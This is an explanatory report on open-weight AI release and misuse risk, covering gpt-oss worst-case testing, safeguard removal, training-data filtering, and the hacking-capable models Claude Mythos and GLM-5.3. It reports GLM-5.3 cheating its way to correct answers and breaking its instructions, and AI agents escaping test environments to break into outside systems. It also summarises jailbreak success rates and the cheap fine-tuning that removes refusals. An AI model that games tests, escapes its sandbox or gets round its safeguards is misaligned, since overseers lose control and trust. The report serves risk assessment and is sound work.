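The benefit to Physical Intelligence of giving π0 away is less certain. Sacra expects feedback from users' recordings and experiments to improve the company's main model. However, an Apache licence does not oblige users to send anything back, a problem Willow Garage also had with ROS. Physical Intelligence can learn from what users publish, but so can Google, Tesla and everyone else. The release may have done more to improve the company's reputation among researchers it wants to hire.

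Free model weights are least useful to a manufacturer that needs a machine it can rely on. According to The Industrial Brain, certifying a robot for food processing costs six figures and takes several months. The paper also raises the question of whether the person who wrote the code, the firm that installed it or the factory that chose it would be liable if an open model made an arm strike a worker. Somebody has to test the whole machine and accept responsibility for it, and can charge for that even if the model is free. Most of the profit may come from this work, as it did for some companies that sell support for Linux.

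### Inspecting a robot at home and stopping it from afar

A language model's mistake produces a bad answer, but a household robot's mistake can injure someone, for example if it drops a pan of boiling water or falls on a child. The robot also carries cameras through people's bedrooms. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, calls it "a scary thought" that a few people in Silicon Valley might control household robots that their owners neither understand nor control.

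Open weights would let an owner run the model on a computer at home, so that no images had to leave the house, and keep using it after the maker went out of business. Reading the weights would not show the owner what a robot will do when a toddler grabs its arm. People have to test the model to find that out, and few owners will, but independent researchers could test the same model that runs in thousands of homes and publish their results. They would also need the software that controls what the robot records and where it sends the recordings, because open weights would not make a robot more private if a secret program uploaded its video.

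The case for restriction is that a manufacturer that finds a dangerous behavior can correct it in every robot at once, or switch the robots off until it has a fix. With open weights, an owner could ignore the correction, or fine-tune the model so that the robot no longer pauses when someone walks past.

Remote control is much better at preventing repeat accidents than first ones. If a model sends three commands a second and the robot's hand is moving at one metre per second, the hand travels about 33 centimetres between commands, so an engineer in another city cannot intervene in time. The robot itself needs limits on force, sensors that detect contact and a stop button that works even if the model fails. Parada describes collision avoidance on board the robot as part of DeepMind's approach, and Hansen and Xu report that their reasoning model halted a humanoid when a person came near and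 resumed once the area was clear. A maker can build such protections into any robot, whether or not it publishes the model's weights.

A maker may be unable to stop robots running its model even if it restricts the model's release. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is meant for robots without an internet connection, so Google could not count on being able to stop one remotely. If a maker does have remote access to every robot, an intruder who breaks into its systems may gain that access too, and a single faulty update could affect all the robots at once.

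Developers can publish tests for this kind of danger without releasing their models. With version 2.5, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary chores. Anyone can try them on an open model. DeepMind also reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a model it used for simulation, resisted 99.5 percent of such attempts, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics-ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company did not identify the higher figure as a score on the new test, while 凤凰网科技 took it to be one. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moves the arms, and outsiders without access to that model cannot measure its resistance themselves.

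Supporters of open and restricted release want mostly compatible things for a household robot. A maker could publish the weights and the video-processing software, offer signed corrections that owners can accept or postpone, and build an emergency stop that no model can override. The main conflict is over owners who change the model, because the maker can no longer vouch for how the robot behaves and visitors to the house have not agreed to be around a modified robot. Cars present a similar problem. Governments let owners modify them but require some modified cars to pass an inspection before they go back on the road.

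## gpt-oss and testing an open model for misuse before release

When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025, it had to allow for the fact that anyone could retrain them after release, and that the modified models would not have to pass an inspection. Tests of the finished models would show only how they behaved as released, so OpenAI also needed to know what a skilled and malicious person could turn them into.

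OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under a permissive Apache licence, in two sizes of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model runs on a single data-centre graphics card and scored close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. It nearly matched o3, a stronger closed model, in conversations about health, and OpenAI thought this could help in poorer countries, where cost and privacy can be obstacles. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman said he wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

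### A deliberately dangerous version

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this inadequate because an attacker would modify the model. At OpenAI, they made private versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests, and trained some of them to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

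They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not build such a model from scratch. Cost alone would hardly have stopped this attacker, since Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), estimated that the computing used to train the larger gpt-oss model cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The attacker would mainly have lacked OpenAI's data and expertise.

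Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified versions of gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High, to judge how dangerous gpt-oss could become. They also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to judge how much danger its release would add.

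| Biology test | Experts' score | Worst-case gpt-oss against experts | Against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Level with all three | Lower |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Lower | Level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
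| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher | Lower |

The worst-case model was good at answering written questions and much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI devised the troubleshooting test because a model may have seen published procedures during training. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their laboratories and introduced errors into them, and twelve other experts set the human baseline. The worst-case model's one-point lead over o3 on this test means little, and o3 scores higher in the model card.

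SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the worst-case gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with contests in which players break into a program to find hidden text. On professional-level contests, the version trained for hacking scored 3 points below o3. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of public code, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

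Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on a promising approach. A better general-purpose model might therefore be better at hacking without any malicious training. These results are already a poor guide to newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which can find real software flaws.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the worst-case versions were below High. The company also judged that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that it might add a little. Both findings contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss.

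The comparison with other open models was uneven in a way that supports OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and let it search the web, but tested the other models mostly as released. A determined attacker could have improved those models too, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

It may also have understated the difference because it measured only test scores. Mowshowitz noted that gpt-oss was faster, cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-funded groups, because retraining and running these models takes so much computing power. A smaller model with the same score makes the same ability available to more people.

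### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data to make the worst-case model better at finding errors in laboratory procedures, the task on which the model had fallen furthest short of the experts.

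The review was narrow. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea (METR, 2025). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study before publishing its account. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

METR also asked what results would have led OpenAI to classify gpt-oss as High. OpenAI first replied that it made such decisions holistically, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders who examine the scores therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the thresholds, or whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release if the model had crossed them.

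OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also left out some possible routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the retrained model. The company could unintentionally make the model more dangerous, using more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

### Marginal risk in six steps

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it would be unable to intervene afterwards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out a way to assess this risk in six steps, which they adapted from computer security. For gpt-oss and biology, the steps look like this:

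1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. OpenAI described a skilled attacker. The danger it feared most involved novices, but one skilled team could modify the model and pass it on to them.
2. Establish the existing risk without the new model. OpenAI measured what three open models and o3 could do. Kapoor and colleagues would also count web searches, and cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack.
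3. Examine existing defences. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and gene synthesis companies can refuse a suspicious order. OpenAI's study did not cover such defences.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. OpenAI found that at least one open model already scored near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Wallace and colleagues called for more investment in such protection but did not assess it.
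6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Wallace and colleagues did this at length. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, some results had wide margins of error, and most tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

OpenAI's work therefore covered the model's capabilities better than the consequences of releasing it. Most earlier work had gaps too. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

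The framework can produce very different risk ratings for different harms. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find. The low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not give attackers the advantage, but both assumptions are less secure in 2026.

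The framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no method for weighing the benefits against the added risk. It also does not cover harms that nobody has thought of. OpenAI still had to judge whether cheaper health advice, privacy and new research were worth a small increase in biological risk. Altman said he believed "far more good than bad" would come of the release.

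### When small increases add up

A developer that asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than existing ones can always find a recent model to compare it with. OpenAI's main open-model comparison was at first DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the worst-case version of gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out during testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. The decision to release would have been harder if OpenAI had finished testing before those two models appeared.

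Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had justified releasing a better model by saying it was not much better, and that other developers could do the same in turn. For example, the best open model might score 60 on a scale where 100 is unacceptably dangerous, and developers might consider improvements of up to 5 percent insignificant. If each release raised the score by 5 percent, the tenth would score about 98 and the eleventh about 103.

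Mowshowitz also replied, in part, that if other companies will release their models whatever OpenAI does, a model that roughly matches theirs makes little difference, and that a rule against any improvement would work only if everyone followed it. This is persuasive if the other companies do ignore OpenAI's decision, but it fails if they also justify releases by comparison with existing models, because gpt-oss then becomes part of the baseline for their next release.

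His main complaint was about competition, which misuse tests do not measure. He called the release a huge mistake because he expected Chinese companies to learn from gpt-oss and train on its output. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there was roughly a 25 percent chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss had been at the High level, but still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

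Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger of gradual increases and recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI judged both. In the example, an absolute limit would stop the sequence at the eleventh release, but only if every leading developer had a similar limit and kept to it, which is difficult to enforce when a company has not published its limit.

Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer has other protections if the tests miss something. This position is notable because Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, helped write the framework.

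Different developers also assume different attackers, which makes their results hard to compare. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) suggests that, before testing, developers describe the assumed attacker's skills, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial, so that they cannot choose a convenient measure afterwards.

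Even a well-planned test may not rule out a danger. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of capability with current methods might soon be "difficult or impossible". OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on ruling out the High capability level. Developers will find that argument harder to make as open models improve, and the 2026 proposals for mandatory testing face the same difficulty.

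### Why added safeguards wear off

A language model learns most of what it knows from the huge body of text used in its initial training. Its developer usually then trains it to refuse harmful requests, using far less data. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so more training can make that knowledge accessible again. Filters give a hosted model further protection by checking what users send and what the model replies, but someone who runs the model on their own machine does not have to use them.

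Researchers have tried to make refusals more durable, with limited success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing protections with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each on one small batch of text. In the same study, even retraining a protected model on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of the best available protections.

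*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this slow and expensive. That would still help by stopping people with little money or skill, but OpenAI imagined an attacker with plenty of both.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

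O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training text would make the model harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team first searched the text for terms connected with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small model, which could restore those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

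O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Models can do well on such questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

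The filtered models knew much less about the target topics, while their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on Wikipedia did not restore the knowledge either.

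This was a demanding test by the standards of earlier research, but it would be cheap for an attacker. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which would cost less than $140 even at $4 per card per hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, and the experiment does not show how well a filtered model would resist such an attacker.

Filtering also doesn't protect against information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web could find such a text itself. Adding another safeguard after training helped the filtered models resist misuse through supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters more when a person needs the model to explain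 the text or combine it with others, because the model adds little if the person could find and understand the text unaided.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had been trained on the full datasets, but they found no clear difference. Many documents repeat the same facts, so halving a dataset may remove few of them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject.

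By 2026 other groups had also reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in this way. In their review, Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies, such as writing insults, and very narrow topics. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered, so outsiders cannot easily work out why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

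Filtering training data also has an uncertain effect on the useful abilities of the most capable models. The strict filter discarded many harmless documents, and tests on a small model that only answers questions may not show what a larger one would lose. A larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. A developer might discover either problem only at the end of an expensive training run and have to start again.

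### Documented harm and forecast harm

The best-documented harm from open models involves images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and other sources, report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had already cited vast numbers of fake sexual images of real people and several incidents with clear victims.

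People had long used Photoshop for such abuse before these models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Open models made it easier, because once someone shares a version adapted to show a particular person, others can use it without any skill, and some image models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the spread of the general models. They would instead act against the adapted versions and the images on the platforms where people share them.

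Most of the evidence on misuse of text models concerns preparation. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled, and that researchers have found some adapted for malicious tasks. Many people want an unrestricted model for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction, so these numbers do not measure how much harm followed. The biological attack that OpenAI tested for is still only a prediction.

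Closed models can also be misused. OpenAI has reported that people used its hosted models to write phishing messages and code for attacks. Users can trick closed models into answering harmful requests, and some companies let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken their safeguards. A fair comparison would therefore be between an open model and a closed model as people actually use it, including when its safeguards fail.

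The developer of a closed model can still withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found after complaints that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

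Misuse of private copies is also hard to trace. Abusive images may be discovered because people share them, but a phishing email seldom shows which model wrote it. A low number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that people rarely misuse open text models.

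## Claude Mythos, GLM-5.3 and models that find software flaws

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it thought the model was too good at hacking to sell to the public. On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 for vetted security partners, and about two weeks later it published the weights.

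Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3 can both find flaws in software and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. A company repairing its own product mainly needs to find the flaws, while an attacker also needs to write exploits. Security teams write exploits too, though, to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which repairs are urgent.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to look for flaws in their own code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use, after which partners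 paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, writing in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. ABI Research adds that Anthropic was short of computing power, a second reason to limit access to a large model.

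Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. This figure counts discoveries, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. They included power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes these industries as poorly represented in the first group. For eight weeks, the head start had therefore gone mostly to technology companies and banks, and much less to the hospitals and utilities that run their software.

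The newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in mid-June the US government limited two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. By August, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Mythos 5 was a version of Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, and only vetted organisations could use it. This is a purer form of structured access than the April programme, because vetting now determines which safeguards a customer gets.

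Gizmodo wrote that the slow rollout looked "more like a marketing gimmick than a true safety precaution" and made Mythos very hard for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The publicity was comparable, but the evidence was much better this time. In 2019 OpenAI had a list of harms it feared, whereas Anthropic's partners had found thousands of serious flaws in software that people were using. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts and completed another simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. A government could therefore check Anthropic's claims, although university researchers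 and journalists mostly could not.

Gizmodo also cites security experts who said that restricting access to the model only gives a handful of players a head start. Anthropic's declared purpose was to provide a head start, so the dispute is over who should get it and whether they have time to use it.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, so all the improvement came from later training. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them then rose further than the designers intended. A developer therefore cannot rely on tests of an earlier model just because the new one shares its base.

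Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 at launch, in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the testers. They confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 of the flaws were of medium to high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. The press reported these totals within three days of the launch, so the testing must have begun before it.

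Z.ai's own scores show where the model was strong:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits, with credit for partial success) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

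On CyberGym, the three newest models score within a point of each other. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 did far better than its predecessor but was still well behind the American models. Baptista and Chen attribute the Fable 5 scores to Mythos 5. If the scores do come from Fable 5 with its safeguards on, as the model card indicates, the unrestricted version may be further ahead than the table shows.

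Z.ai took precautions against cheating, such as deleting the code's change history, where a model could look up the answer. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) shows why such precautions were needed. It describes separate tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

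On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model had strong abilities of the kind Mythos Preview had shown in April, but lacked meaningful safeguards. Vonk, a Dutch writer who usually argues for running models at home, sets out the numbers in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

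Anthropic ran ExploitBench more strictly than Z.ai had and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks from open source projects, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic took the change as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, though four tasks would be weak evidence of that by themselves.

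The sessions with Anthropic's researchers are more persuasive. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into an attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

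The researchers tried three simple ways around the safeguards in a simulated world, 50 times per variant. GLM-5.3 went along with the harmful task in 64, 92 and 100 percent of attempts, depending on the method. None of the methods works on Claude through Anthropic's API, which doesn't allow two of them. Anthropic also made a version of GLM-5.3 that hardly refused anything, for about $4,400 in computing, and estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the release. Earlier research had already shown how easily training removes refusals, but not in an open model this good at hacking.

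Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor whose main selling point is that anyone can download it. Vonk also notes that the study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The choice of comparison helps Anthropic's case too, because Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and describing GLM-5.3 as "almost as good as Mythos" sounds more alarming than describing it as "well behind the current models".

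The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had made the second kind of comparison twelve days earlier. Vonk reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1 percent on ExploitBench and the best American model 100 percent, taking the best of three attempts and giving partial credit. The two assessments are compatible, since a model four months behind in August would be about level with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's account of what the model can do also has support from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

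Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is more open to dispute. Z.ai says it withheld the weights for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model, and Vonk notes that Anthropic does not mention this. GLM-5.3 also refuses a direct request to attack a critical system. Removing that refusal costs $1,200, so whether it is a meaningful safeguard depends on the attacker. It would stop a casual attacker who asks directly, but only until he downloads a copy that someone else has modified. He would still have to rent data-centre hardware to run the model, which has 753 billion parameters.

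*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises a reply of 6 October by Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely. Lambert said that more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of a wave of attacks within weeks. It is weak evidence about the following year, because victims often discover a break-in months later.

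Closed models had also caused incidents, since keeping the weights private doesn't stop the developer's own agents from doing harm. In the weeks before, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, according to a WIRED article that traeai reposted.

### When publication helps the defender

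Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned the argument into a general account of when publishing helps people who want to prevent harm more than people who want to cause it. The balance depends on several things:

- whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway;
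- whether each side has the skill and resources to use it;
- whether an effective defence exists, and how much effort people will put into finding it;
- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

The criteria on this list mostly favor publishing an ordinary software flaw. A criminal or a spy agency may already know about it, so keeping it secret may protect nobody. The developer can usually repair it with a few lines of code, and copies of the repair cost almost nothing. Researchers therefore commonly tell the developer first and publish later, often after 90 days. Publishing the flaw gives a slow developer a reason to hurry and lets users know that they need the repair.

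Software varies most on the last condition. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner may need the manufacturer's approval before anyone changes its software, and an old home router may never get a fix. Owners of robots that still run the original ROS face much the same problem.

Biology does badly on the list. Suppose someone publishes a way to make a virus more contagious. Few people could use it, which is some protection, but others could copy it in seconds, and no developer can repair the human body. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus behind Covid-19 in January 2020, and even with a very large and well-funded effort, American and British regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until that December. Getting doses to billions of people then took much longer.

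Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the conclusions of software security without checking whether the same conditions held. Models like GLM-5.3 make that warning relevant even to software. When a researcher publishes one flaw, attackers learn about it, but the developer also learns what to repair. Publishing a model gives attackers a way to find thousands of unlisted flaws. Defenders can use the model too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, but they have to find and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that they missed.

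In effect, Anthropic applied to a whole model the custom of telling a developer about a flaw before telling the public. Z.ai did the same on a much shorter schedule. The method suits software because defenders can use the restricted model to make their products safer before others get it. It works poorly for biology. A vaccine company with early access to a better model might design a vaccine sooner, but it could not vaccinate people in advance against every virus an attacker might make. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to withhold the ability for much longer, or keep it out of the model from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do by filtering the training text.

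### How many months a restriction buys

The head start lasts until an open model catches up, and several groups have tried to measure how long that takes. They generally take a new open model, identify the older closed model it matches, and count the months between the two release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed source. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months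 behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI also independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and none includes active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance. It warns that the result does not predict how quickly open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

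The research group Epoch AI made a later estimate in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, a group that excludes any model only vetted organisations can use.

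| Estimate | Open model | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best models differ by two or three months. Counted back from mid-August, CAISI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while Epoch AI's puts it level with those of January or February. The choice of tests can easily produce such a difference, because GLM-5.3 matches the leading models at finding flaws but is far behind at exploiting them.

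Price also matters, and a gap measured in months doesn't include it. On AISI's simulated network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 runs of the weaker model for the price of one run of the stronger. More attempts would help with a step that the weaker model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

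Whether four or seven months is long enough depends on how fast people repair software. Google's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) found that developers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws its researchers reported in 2021. Users then have to install the repair. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once a repair was available, organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8 percent remained after a year.

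If those times are typical, half of the affected systems are safe about 107 days after someone discovers a flaw. The head start helps less with flaws found late in it. The last column shows how early a defender must find a flaw for half of the systems to be safe before an equally good open model appears.

| Head start | Days | Latest discovery that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's delay before publishing the weights | 14 | None |
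| Three months (Raschka's gap) | 91 | None |
| Four months (the shortest hacking gap) | 122 | Day 15 |
| Mythos Preview to the GLM-5.3 weights | About 143 | Day 36 |
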